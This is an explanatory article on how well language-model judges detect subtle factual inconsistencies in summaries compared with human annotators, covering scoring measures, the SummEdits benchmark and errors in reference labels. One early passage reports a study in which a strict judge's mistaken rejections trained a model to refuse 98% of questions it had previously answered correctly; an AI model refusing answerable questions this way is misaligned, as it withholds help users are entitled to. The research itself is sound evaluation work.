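# How well language models detect subtle factual inconsistency compared with human annotators

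## What the judges must detect and how they are scored

A text is factually consistent with its source, or faithful to it, when it contains nothing that the source contradicts or fails to support. The source may be a news article, a meeting transcript, a recorded doctor's visit or a web page found by a search tool. Traditionally, hired annotators read the text beside its source and label it consistent or inconsistent. LLM judges now do much of this work. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to give a verdict or a score on a text, often one that another model wrote.

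Developers use these verdicts to compare, release and train models. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) ranks models by how closely their long answers stick to a supplied document. Its scores come from three judge models, and a single unsupported claim is enough for a judge to fail a whole answer. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that the rates judges measure inform decisions about releasing models. In training, the method in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) rewards a model partly according to whether a judge finds support for its key claims in the cited documents.

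A judge's mistakes can pass into the model it trains. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used LLM judges as the reward while teaching small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. The damage came from consistent errors on a recognisable kind of question. Wrong verdicts on single answers hardly spread. These judges had no source to check against, so the result bears on faithfulness only by analogy, but it suggests that a judge that regularly misjudges one kind of fault is a bigger worry than one that errs at random.

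### One passage, five summaries

Consider a short invented news item:

> On Tuesday the town council voted five to four to close the Mill Street bridge to lorries from June. In March engineers found cracks in two of the bridge's six piers. The engineers said that cars could keep using the bridge as long as repairs start before winter. The council has not yet found the money for repairs.

Here are five summaries of it, one sound and four with a fault.

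| Version | Summary |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The council voted narrowly to close the Mill Street bridge to lorries from June, after engineers found cracks in two piers. Cars can keep using it if repairs start before winter, but the council has yet to find the money. |
| One altered word | The council voted narrowly to close the Mill Street bridge to lorries from June, after engineers found cracks in two piers. Cars can keep using it if repairs **finish** before winter, but the council has yet to find the money. |
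| Unsupported addition | The council voted narrowly to close the Mill Street bridge to lorries from June, after engineers found cracks in two piers, **the result of decades of heavy traffic**. Cars can keep using it if repairs start before winter, but the council has yet to find the money. |
| Omission | The council voted narrowly to close the Mill Street bridge to lorries from June, after engineers found cracks in two piers. Cars can keep using it if repairs start before winter. |
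| Misleading implication | In March engineers found cracks in two piers of the Mill Street bridge. Four councillors voted against closing it to lorries. Cars can keep using it, and the council has not found the money for repairs. |

A reader who remembers only the gist of a passage will reject a plain falsehood, such as a claim that the council voted to demolish the bridge, because it contradicts the whole passage. Knowing the gist does not help the reader detect the four faults in the table.

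Replacing "start" with "finish" leaves the sentence fluent, and almost every word still matches the source. The judge has to find the relevant clause and compare the verbs. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) introduced the SummEdits benchmark, which is built from small edits like this. One edit changed "limited" training data to "abundant".

The remark about heavy traffic is harder in a different way, because no sentence in the source contradicts it. The judge must search the whole passage to establish that nothing supports it. Background knowledge makes the error harder to spot, since traffic is a likely cause of cracks and the remark might be true. *SummaC* (2021) is a collection of six datasets of labelled summaries. One of them separates intrinsic errors, which garble material from the source, from extrinsic errors, which add outside material that may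 be accurate. *SummaC* labels both inconsistent, so an accurate addition still counts as unfaithful if the source does not support it.

In the version with the omission, the source supports every statement, so a judge that checks the summary sentence by sentence will not notice the missing money. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that an omission in an AI-drafted clinical note "leaves no text to point at". The judge has to check the source for details the summary leaves out and then decide which of them matter, since even the faithful version drops the day of the vote and the number of piers. The summary with the omission is also strictly *consistent*, because it contains nothing that the source fails to support, so a judge that has to rule only on consistency would be right to pass it.

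The last version leads a reader to think that the council overrode its engineers and left a cracked bridge open to everyone. In fact the council closed it to lorries, and the engineers approved of cars using it. The source supports each statement, so the judge must work out what a reader would infer and check *that* against the source. Such summaries occur in practice. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 summaries made up entirely of sentences or fragments copied from news articles. Annotators found that 4.9% of them misled readers even though no pronoun or linking word had been separated from the context it needed. One could give the impression that football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest. Reports of scientific studies can mislead in a similar way through spin, which is wording that makes the results look more favourable than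 the data support.

Omission and misleading implication overlap. A reader who never learns about the missing money may well assume that repairs are on the way. But an altered word or an invented cause is an error in the text itself, so a judge can quote it.

### Annotators and preference raters

Nearly all the human figures in this field come from annotators who were told to check a text against its source. Preference raters see two answers and pick the better one, usually without fully checking them against any source. Developers use these preference ratings both to train models and to rank them. An annotator's score shows what people can find when they are looking for inconsistencies, so it doesn't measure what preference raters notice.

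*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compares the two tasks. One group of crowdworkers marked model outputs for ten kinds of error, including inconsistency, defined as changing or misrepresenting information from the request. A separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important, a task closely related to choosing between two answers. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. In a further experiment, crowdworkers who were told to look for errors still reported fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers found in a sample they checked themselves, and the shortfall grew when the text sounded assertive.

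Votes on answers with citations also give evidence of what raters attend to. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gathered about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers that cite web pages. For about 800 conversations, an LLM-based pipeline labelled each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.29), but so were irrelevant ones (0.27), and contradicting ones had no significant association. These are only correlations. In *SciArena* (2025), by contrast, researchers comparing answers to scientific questions clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. So some raters do seem to care whether citations support the claims, but neither dataset measures the share of subtle faults that raters catch.

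### From verdicts to scores

To score a judge, a benchmark needs reference labels, the verdicts that it treats as correct. Suppose it holds 100 faithful summaries and 100 flawed ones, and a judge passes 90 of the faithful summaries and flags 70 of the flawed ones. Its *detection rate*, the share of flawed texts that it flags, is 70%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound texts that it flags, is 10%. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of sound texts passed and the share of flawed texts flagged:

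balanced accuracy = (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80%

A detection rate alone can't show how good a judge is, because a judge that flags every text detects every flaw. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can also mislead because it depends on how many of the texts contain flaws. The table shows how the same three judges score when that proportion changes.

| Judge | Plain accuracy, 50% of texts faithful | Plain accuracy, 90% of texts faithful | Balanced accuracy, either mix |
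|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of faithful texts, flags 70% of flawed ones | 80% | 88% | 80% |
| Passes everything | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 50% | 10% | 50% |

When 90% of the texts are faithful, a judge that passes every text gets 90% plain accuracy without finding a single fault, and can score higher than a judge that finds some. Real datasets can be this unbalanced. Among the six in *SummaC*, the share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%. Under balanced accuracy, a judge that passes every text and a judge that fails every text both score 50%, the same as random guessing.

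The choice of measure can change which judge a developer picks. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%), but A has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). They argue for A because the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate determines how much of a real difference between models shows up in the results. For example, if one summarising model has flaws in 10% of its summaries and another in 20%, the judge described above, with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, will flag about 16% of the first model's summaries (0.7 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%) and 22% of the second's. The measured gap is then six points instead of ten.

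That is a good argument for using balanced accuracy to compare models, but a weaker one when somebody has to read every flagged text and loses time to each false alarm. The average also hides how the two rates differ. A judge that passes 70% of sound texts and flags 90% of flawed ones also scores 80%, but would behave very differently in use. Both rates are therefore useful wherever a study reports them.

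*Cohen's kappa* answers another question, namely how far two annotators (or an annotator and a judge) agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The example judge agrees with the reference labels on 160 of 200 summaries, or 80%. The labels call half of the summaries faithful and the judge passes 60% of them, so random labelling at those rates would agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, giving (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an LLM judge labelled whether responses broke a given rule, and their raw agreement was 86.7% but kappa was only 0.71. Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same clinical details without a written rubric, and kappa was only 0.177. With a rubric, a different pair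 of models grading a larger set of details reached 0.662.

A high kappa does not mean the labels are correct, because two annotators who both skim past "finish" agree with each other but are both wrong. Kappa can also be very low despite high agreement when faults are rare. If each of two annotators flags five summaries in a hundred and they never flag the same one, they agree on 90% of the items, yet kappa is slightly below zero.

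### What a fair comparison needs

The human baseline is the score people get on the same items when their answers are compared with the reference labels. It can be hard to compare with a model's score because people and models are often tested under different conditions.

For a fair comparison, models and people need to be tested on the same items. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that on almost every task in SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, the models answered the full test set but people answered only part of it. On one task, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test set.

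People and LLM judges also need the same information. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared people with four LLM judges on pairs of cited answers to scientific questions. The people could open the cited sources, while the judges saw only the answers. On the *SciArena* pairs, the judges favoured answers with more varied citations more strongly than people did, but it is unknown how much of that gap would remain if the judges could also read the cited sources.

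The model and the human annotators must also be answering the same question. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one judge flagged 12 claims that an annotator had accepted as supported. The researchers interpret this as the model applying a stricter standard for overstatement to borderline claims. If so, the disagreements should not all be counted as mistakes. The right verdict on the bridge summary with the omission similarly depends on whether the judge must check only consistency or completeness too. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends testing people on the exact items and wording that the model receives.

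The reference labels should come from neither the annotators being scored nor a model. If the annotators' majority view is the reference, their score partly measures how well they agree with one another, and a model that finds an error they all missed is marked wrong. If a model supplies the labels, it may struggle with the same items as the model under test, and their shared mistakes count as correct answers. Labels are closest to neutral when researchers insert errors into text they have already verified, because they know what they changed. Someone must still confirm that each change altered the meaning, and even careful reference labels contain errors.

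## Small edits to correct summaries: the SummEdits benchmark

SummEdits, the source of the earlier example of "limited" turned into "abundant", is built by inserting errors into text that somebody has already verified. Laban and colleagues designed it because they distrusted the labels in older collections. In those, an annotator usually reads a whole document and a machine-written summary, then gives a single verdict. The work is slow, and annotators often disagree. Some researchers needed ten or more crowdworkers per summary to reach any consensus. The team also found inconsistencies in AggreFact, a popular collection, that its annotators had missed. Laban and colleagues therefore had people check a small number of summaries thoroughly, then judge only small changes to them.

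### How the items are made

SummEdits starts with a document and a *seed summary*, written by a person or a model. An annotator reads both and checks whether the summary contains any information that the document lacks, and whether it has any other problem, such as an incomplete sentence. The second check is included because clumsy or broken text could distract a judge from the facts. A pair is removed if the annotator finds either kind of problem, and only 58% of the seeds survived. ChatGPT wrote the seeds in five of the ten domains, and annotators found 17.8% of those inconsistent with their documents.

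Next, a language model writes about thirty edited versions of each surviving seed. Each version should change only a few words. Some edits change the meaning and others preserve it. The team used GPT-3.5-turbo for this step because most of the other models they tried rewrote the whole summary.

The annotator who checked the seed then labels every edited version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. The screen shows the document beside the seed and its edited versions, with deleted and inserted words marked. "Borderline" covers edits that make the summary unclear or whose effect is a matter of interpretation, and the team encourages annotators to use it whenever they are unsure. The team then drops the borderline versions, about 6% of the total.

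The protocol saves time because the same person confirms that the original summary is correct and then judges the edited versions. Having just read the document, that person needs little extra time to decide whether swapping one phrase makes the summary wrong.

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, print four edited versions of one summary together with its source, a five-line chat. Ann asks Mike to buy some butter and he agrees. Mike then asks whether they have any milk, and Ann checks and finds some in the fridge. The words that the versions share show that the seed said much the same. This is what changed in each:

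| Changes to the seed summary | Label |
|---|---|
| "buy" became "fetch", "asks" became "enquires", "checking" became "examining" | Consistent |
| "buy" became "acquire", "asks" became "questions", "checking" became "examining" | Consistent |
| "butter" became "ghee" | Inconsistent |
| "butter" became "unsalted butter", "some" milk became "none" | Inconsistent |

The "acquire" version has three altered phrases and some awkward wording, such as "questions if there is any milk", but it reports the same events. The "ghee" version reads well but has one wrong word. Ghee is a kind of butter and a plausible thing to buy, but Ann did not ask for it. A judge that reacts to odd wording would flag the "acquire" version instead of the "ghee" version. The last version contains two errors, an unsupported detail ("unsalted") and a contradiction ("none"), so a judge can overlook one and still give the right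 verdict.

The amount of editing also doesn't reveal whether a summary is consistent. *SummEdits* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the work, reports that consistent summaries differ from their seeds by an average of 3.6 inserted and 3.7 deleted words, and inconsistent ones by an average of 3.6 inserted and 3.4 deleted words.

### Size, cost and agreement

The benchmark contains 6,348 edited summaries, of which 37% are consistent. The sources are all in English and mostly shorter than 2,000 words. They include news articles, US bills, scenes from Shakespeare, and sales calls and emails that ChatGPT wrote from scratch.

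Annotation took about 150 hours and cost about $3,000, or $300 per domain. That is less than a minute and a half per item, including time spent reading the documents. The paper on FRANK, an older collection, estimated 30 minutes per summary. At that speed and similar pay, a domain the size of those in SummEdits would cost around $6,000.

To measure agreement, the team had more than one annotator label at least a fifth of each domain, for a total of 1,419 items. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.82 with all three labels included, and ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 across domains. The average rose to 0.92 after the team removed every item that any annotator had labeled borderline.

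Part of that rise is automatic, because the items removed are the ones that made people hesitate. The high kappa shows that other trained annotators would mostly assign the same labels. But removing those items also leaves out the doubtful cases a judge would meet in ordinary use, so both human and model scores on SummEdits measure performance on fairly clear-cut questions.

### The scores in 2023

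Laban and colleagues gave every language model the document, one edited summary and the same short instruction, without worked examples. GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Many others were not far above chance, including Anthropic's Claude 1.3 at 59.8%. Only four language models beat QAFactEval (65.7%), an older specialised program that turns a summary into questions and checks whether the document gives the same answers. The team estimated human performance at 90.9%.

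The table also includes GPT-4's result when it received the seed summary along with the document, which is very important for interpreting the human performance figure.

| Domain | Items | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with seed summary | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 819 | 83.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Podcasts | 500 | 83.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| US bills | 853 | 71.1% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Chats | 664 | 82.9% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
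| Shakespeare scenes | 814 | 84.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Scientific abstracts | 466 | 82.4% | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| Meetings | 431 | 80.4% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| Earnings calls | 668 | 88.0% | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| Sales emails | 613 | 80.1% | 83.5% | 87.4% |
| Sales calls | 520 | 87.6% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| **Average** | | **82.4%** | **88.9%** | **90.9%** |

In the legal domain, which consists of summaries of US bills, GPT-4 scored 71.1%, nine points below its next-lowest domain score. No other model scored above 64%. People scored 87.5%, only slightly below their average across domains.

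GPT-4 also detected some kinds of edit more reliably than others. The team sorted the inconsistent summaries by the kinds of edit that made them wrong, and one summary could contain several kinds.

| Kind of edit | Share of inconsistent summaries | GPT-4 | Average of 13 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed name or phrase | 78% | 82.2% | 61.4% |
| A word replaced by its opposite | 48% | 81.3% | 62.9% |
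| An added fact without support | 22% | 87.0% | 64.1% |
| An inserted negation | 18% | 92.7% | 69.7% |

These scores are balanced accuracies, which understate differences in detection rate. If every row uses the same sound summaries, GPT-4's false-alarm rate is the same in each row, and only its detection rate can differ. The detection rate makes up half of balanced accuracy, so the 11-point gap between negations and opposites would mean that GPT-4 caught about 23 percentage points more of the summaries with negations.

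Detectors did better on summaries that contained more kinds of edit. GPT-4 scored 81.0% on summaries with one kind, 83.0% with two, 92.0% with three and 94.3% with all four. The average over all the detectors rose from 59.2% with one kind to 74.1% with four. This complicates the comparison between kinds of edit, because a summary counted under negation may also contain a changed name that made the inconsistency easier to detect. The sorting is also imperfect, since GPT-4 did it after the team had tested its labels against 200 summaries that one member had sorted by hand. The human score isn't broken down by kind of edit, so the data can't show whether people also find negations easiest to detect.

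The preprint contains a cleaner test of single errors. It uses 150 examples from FactCC, an older benchmark in which simple rules change one item in a sentence. Of these, 25 are correct and the rest are split evenly among five kinds of error. Averaged over a range of prompts, GPT-4 caught 84% of the swapped numbers, 82% of the negated sentences, 77% of the swapped names, 75% of the swapped dates and 74% of the swapped pronouns. Negation was therefore not especially easy to detect when it was the only error, although 25 examples of each kind are too few to rank the kinds reliably.

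Detection scores also depend on who or what makes the edits. On FactCC's rule-made swaps, a specialised detector from the *SummaC* team scored 96.8%, ahead of GPT-4's 91.3% with its best type of prompt. On SummEdits, the same detector scored 58.8% and GPT-4 scored 82.4%. Laban and colleagues suspect that the specialised detectors were fitted too closely to one simple kind of error. A high score on mechanical swaps is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find fluent edits.

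### What the human figure measures

Although people and GPT-4 did different tasks, the paper's abstract cites GPT-4's score, 8% below people's, as evidence of gaps in the models' reasoning about facts.

The annotators knew that the seed summary was correct because they had checked it themselves. They could see which words had changed, and they judged about thirty versions of the same summary in a row. In the bridge example, an annotator would see "start" crossed out and replaced with "finish", and would only have to decide whether that change made the summary wrong. GPT-4 received the document and the finished summary, with no sign of whether or where the summary had been edited, so it had to compare every clause with the document.

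The comparison is fairer when GPT-4 also sees the seed summary, which the human annotators already had. With the seed added to the end of the document, GPT-4's average rose from 82.4% to 88.9%. This cuts the reported gap between GPT-4 and people by about three quarters, from 8.5 points to 2.

The effect is largest on the bills, where the gap falls from 16.4 points to 2. GPT-4 could evidently recognise most of the harmful edits to a legal summary when it had a correct version to compare, but it mainly had trouble matching the summary to the text of the bill. Laban and colleagues also conclude that, across the whole benchmark, the difficulty is in matching the summary's facts to the document without knowing that the summary has been edited.

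Even the remaining two points are hard to interpret. The annotators saw the changes marked, while GPT-4 had to find them by comparing two summaries. GPT-4's score also covers the full benchmark, whereas the human score covers only the items with more than one annotator. The human score for each domain is therefore based on an average of about 140 items, so a difference of two or three points in a single domain could easily be chance.

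The people being scored also came from the group that produced the reference labels. Two professional annotators did most of the labelling, and three of the researchers also labelled to check quality. The professionals had practised on ten seeds that the researchers had already labelled, and had discussed the disagreements. The human score therefore depends heavily on how well the group agreed. It is highest for Shakespeare and earnings calls, which also have the highest kappa (0.96), and lowest for sales emails, which have the lowest kappa (0.87).

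By that standard, the human estimate of 90.9% may be too low. In a set where 37% of the summaries are consistent, a kappa of 0.92 corresponds to agreement on roughly 96% of items. The estimate is possibly lower because "borderline" verdicts were counted as mistakes, but that is only a guess from the arithmetic.

SummEdits lacks a score for people who see only what GPT-4 saw in its main test, the document and one edited summary. They would probably score below 90.9%. The protocol exists because judging a marked edit is easier than judging a whole summary, and annotators who judge whole summaries agree much less. It is unknown whether the drop would be a few points, which would leave people ahead of GPT-4, or large enough to put them behind it.

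Showing annotators the seed summary and the marked changes probably made the reference labels more accurate, so GPT-4's score of 82.4% is still good evidence of how well it found small errors in 2023. The human score of 90.9% mostly shows that trained people can consistently judge whether a marked change matters.

### A score from 2026

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, but few researchers have published new scores on the original task. Salesforce, where the team worked, keeps a leaderboard with the data. It lists Claude 2.1 at 74.4% and Gemini Pro at 75.5%, both below GPT-4. Several recent papers use the summaries for other tasks. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) tests methods for repairing the errors in the 819 news items, and *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) does the same with 100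 of them. *PrefixNLI* (2025) cuts the summaries short to test whether a detector can flag an error as soon as it appears. Scores on these tasks are weak evidence of how well a judge would classify the complete summaries.

Asgari and colleagues provide an October 2026 score for complete summaries. They asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to pass or fail 146 summaries of 38 conversations from the chat and meeting domains, without giving it a list of things to check. Half the summaries were consistent and half were inconsistent. Averaged over two runs, the model passed 91.1% of the consistent summaries and caught 76.0% of the inconsistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 83.6%.

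| Judge | What the judge saw | Items | Chats | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | Source, verified seed summary, marked edits | Those with more than one annotator | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4 with seed, 2023 | Source, seed summary, edited summary | All 1,095 | 86.3% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Source, edited summary | All 1,095 | 82.9% | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2026 | Source, edited summary | 146 from both domains | 83.6% combined | 83.6% combined |

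The evidence is too limited to establish how much models have improved since GPT-4 or how far this model remains behind people. Taken at face value, the scores show a gain of about two points over three and a half years and a remaining gap of six or seven points.

One reason is the small sample. In an average run, Sonnet 5.5 missed 17 or 18 of the 73 inconsistent summaries and wrongly marked six or seven of the 73 consistent ones as inconsistent. With so few summaries, the 95% margin of error on its balanced accuracy is about six points either way. That range includes both of GPT-4's scores and almost reaches the lower of the two human scores. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the summaries are not all independent tests, with up to four describing the same conversation.

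Asgari and colleagues also used a different procedure. They gave the model its items in batches and never put two summaries of the same conversation in one batch, so it could not compare versions as the annotators did. They also wrote their own instructions. Prompt wording affects the results, since adding a checklist made the same model catch more inconsistent summaries but also reject more consistent ones. Nobody has run GPT-4 and Sonnet 5.5 with the same prompt on the same 146 items, so it is unclear how much of the two-point difference comes from the models.

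The labels also depend on conventions that the annotators settled among themselves and that a model given only the source and the summary has to infer. In one news item, the seed stated that European Commission employees "are now forced" to delete TikTok from their work devices. An edited version changed "forced" to "instructed" and "delete" to "remove", and the annotators accepted it as consistent. A careful reader could object that being instructed is weaker than being forced.

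Sonnet 5.5 probably lost some points this way. In another part of the study, the researchers showed 46 of the labelled summaries to a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, along with the verdicts Sonnet 5.5 had reached using a checklist. Opus 5.5 concluded that the annotators had accepted loose phrasing and plausible interpretations but rejected claims that several people agreed on something when only one had said it. This is a model's interpretation of a small sample, and the verdicts came from a different prompt. Only a review of each missed summary would show how many contain an error the model overlooked and how many depend on convention.

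Newer models' scores on SummEdits could also be inflated, because the whole benchmark has been online since 2023. A 2026 model may have been trained on the sources, the edited summaries and even the labels. Laban and colleagues chose news articles from February 2023 so that the models they tested could not have been trained on them, but the chats and meetings came from datasets that were already public.

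The new score covers only short conversations, with doubtful cases removed. On these, a recent model with a simple instruction still passed about a quarter of the summaries that trained annotators had called inconsistent, and it made more than twice as many missed faults as false alarms. The 2023 results give only balanced accuracy, so they don't show whether GPT-4's errors were skewed the same way.

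### Single, harder edits

Laban and colleagues suggested that a harder benchmark should use only one kind of edit per summary, because judges do better when a summary contains several kinds of error. GPT-3.5-turbo's edits often changed several things at once, and some were easy to spot. People can write subtler edits by hand, but that is slow and expensive.

SummExecEdit, which Thorat, Laban and Wu released in December 2024, makes the edits more controlled by having a model specify an exact stretch of the summary and its replacement. A program then replaces the text, which is why the edits are called "executable". The rest of the text stays the same, so the model can't rewrite the summary or scatter small changes through it.

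The best model in that study, Claude 3 Opus, scored 0.67 on detecting the errors and 0.49 when it also had to explain them correctly. Because both the models and the items differ, the gap between its detection score and GPT-4's 82.4% on SummEdits does not show how much harder the new edits are. The headline results include no human baseline, and people might also find these edits harder, particularly without a verified summary to compare them with.

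## Where the human score comes from and how often people are wrong

SummEdits gave its annotators a verified summary to work from. Annotators for most other benchmarks had only a document and a machine-written summary, and their labels now count as the correct answers. A model's score on those benchmarks, and any human score reported with it, therefore depends partly on how often those annotators were right.

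### Turning several opinions into one label

Benchmark designers hire either crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online and usually have little training, or experts, who are often researchers in the field. Several people normally label each item, so the designers need a rule for merging their answers. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such rules from TRUE, a collection of eleven older datasets converted to yes-or-no labels. For SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, three experts scored consistency from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as consistent in TRUE only if all three gave it a 5. For QAGS-C, a set of 235 summaries, three annotators judged each sentence separately. A sentence counts as consistent if at least two of them judged it so, and a summary counts as consistent only if all its sentences do.

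Under both rules, a single unsupported sentence fails the whole summary, which is the usual standard in this field. The rules differ in how much one annotator's objection counts, which matters a lot for subtle faults. Suppose each of three annotators notices a particular fault 70% of the time, wrongly objects to a sound summary 10% of the time, and works independently of the others.

| Rule | Flawed summaries labelled inconsistent | Sound summaries labelled inconsistent |
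|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 70% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 78% | 3% |
| Any one objection is enough | 97% | 27% |

A majority vote is good at removing careless objections but still leaves more than a fifth of the flawed summaries with the wrong label. If each of three annotators notices a fault only 40% of the time, the vote catches it just 35% of the time, which is worse than a single annotator. This happens because an annotator who notices the fault is often outvoted by two who miss it.

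The human score comes from the same answers as the reference labels, which can inflate it. If a study scores each annotator against a majority that includes that annotator's own vote, three people flipping coins will each score 75% on average, since each is outvoted only when both of the others give the opposite answer. Comparing each person with only the other two gives 50%. A cleaner method is to recruit new people and score them against other people's labels. SummEdits did not use this method for its estimate of 90.9%.

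### What wrong labels do to a score

Call a judge's true accuracy *a* and the share of wrong labels *e*, and assume for now that the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the label mistakes. The benchmark marks a verdict as right in two situations. Either the judge and the label are both right, which happens a(1 − e) of the time, or both are wrong, which happens (1 − a)e of the time. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong answers always match. So:

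measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A judge that is right 95% of the time, scored on labels of which 7% are wrong, will score about 88.7% (0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07) if its errors are independent of the label errors. In general, a judge with accuracy a scores a − e(2a − 1) on labels with error rate e, so label errors lower the scores of the most accurate judges most and don't affect the expected score of a judge that guesses by coin flip.

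| True accuracy | Score with 7% of labels wrong | Score with 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.0% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 88.7% | 77.0% |
| 80% | 75.8% | 68.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Wrong labels also reduce the measured differences between judges. The 15-point difference between the second and third rows shrinks to 12.9 points when 7% of labels are wrong and to 9 points when 20% are.

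The assumption that mistakes are unrelated is weak, particularly when comparing models with people. A second judge that is right only 93% of the time, but errs on exactly the 7% of items whose labels are wrong, would score 100%, while the first, more accurate judge scores 88.7%. Annotators who share training, habits and conventions with the people who made the labels are the most likely to share their mistakes. Label errors will therefore tend to lower a model's score more than they lower the human baseline.

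When annotators overlook a fault and a judge finds it, the finding counts as a false alarm. If 7% of the summaries labelled consistent actually contain a fault, a perfect judge will have a false-alarm rate of 7%.

### How many labels are wrong

Laban and colleagues found labelling errors in AggreFact before they built SummEdits. GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 73.6% on AggreFact, an older specialised program had 76.0%, and nothing reached 80%. An annotator then checked GPT-4's explanations for the 101 summaries that it had flagged as inconsistent but that were labelled consistent in AggreFact. In 80 of them, the explanation was correct or partly correct, meaning that it identified at least one real inconsistency that the original annotators had missed. By the team's count, at least 6% of AggreFact's labels were wrong.

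This audit could only find inconsistencies that the original annotators had missed, because it excluded summaries that were labelled inconsistent in AggreFact but that GPT-4 had judged consistent. The annotator also started from GPT-4's explanation instead of first judging the summary without it.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) avoided both weaknesses in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*. They drew 160 items from each of four TRUE datasets, had GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 label them under four prompts, and averaged the answers into one verdict for each item. When that verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers labelled the item again without seeing the label or the verdict, then discussed any disagreements.

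| Dataset | What the text is | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements the label lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Replies in a conversation | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

These error rates are high, about 13% across the four datasets. The last column, which follows from the two before it, gives the share of disagreements in which the label was wrong. Overall this was 84 of 182, or 46%, so when the two disagreed, the models were still wrong slightly more often than the labels. But when the models put more than 95% probability on their answer, the label was wrong in over two-thirds of disagreements.

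In 58% of the wrong labels, the original annotators had marked consistent text as inconsistent. For example, the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" is labeled inconsistent in BEGIN, although the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The AggreFact audit could detect errors in only one direction, so it probably gives a one-sided picture of the mistakes people make.

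On the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. According to the formula, a judge that is right 83% of the time should score about 74% when 13% of the labels are wrong, which is close to GPT-4's original score. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on the original labels, fell from 76% to 73%, and it dropped from second place to eighth among nine models. It had learned the annotators' mistakes, and repeating them had raised its score on the uncorrected benchmark.

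### Experts and crowd workers

Before discussing the disputed items, the study's two experts agreed on 75.7% of them (kappa 0.49). Afterwards they agreed on 93.2% (kappa 0.85). These items were harder than average, since a model and a label had already disagreed about them. Of the verdicts that changed, 69.3% moved from consistent to inconsistent, typically because one expert had found a problem that the other had missed. Discussion, unlike a vote, lets the expert who found the problem show it to the other.

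Three crowd workers also labelled each of 400 items, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.07). By majority vote, they called 75.8% of the items consistent. Of the items that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent under both the original and the corrected label. These figures exclude nearly half of all submissions, which the researchers had rejected, for instance because the worker had pasted in part of the text as an explanation.

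Nahum and colleagues note that they tested cheap crowd workers, who needed only 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate to qualify. SummEval's crowd workers needed 10,000 approved tasks, and they agreed with one another nearly as well as SummEval's experts did (0.50 against 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that suits numerical scores), but their scores had almost no correlation with the experts' scores.

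GPT-4's own kappa of 0.71 measures how often it agreed with itself when the researchers reworded the question. Comparing that kappa with these figures doesn't show that GPT-4 is about as reliable as an expert, because a model can repeat the same mistake under all four wordings.

### The errors that nobody reviewed

Both studies reviewed only the items where a model and a label disagreed. When the two agree on a wrong answer, the label stays wrong and the model's answer counts as correct.

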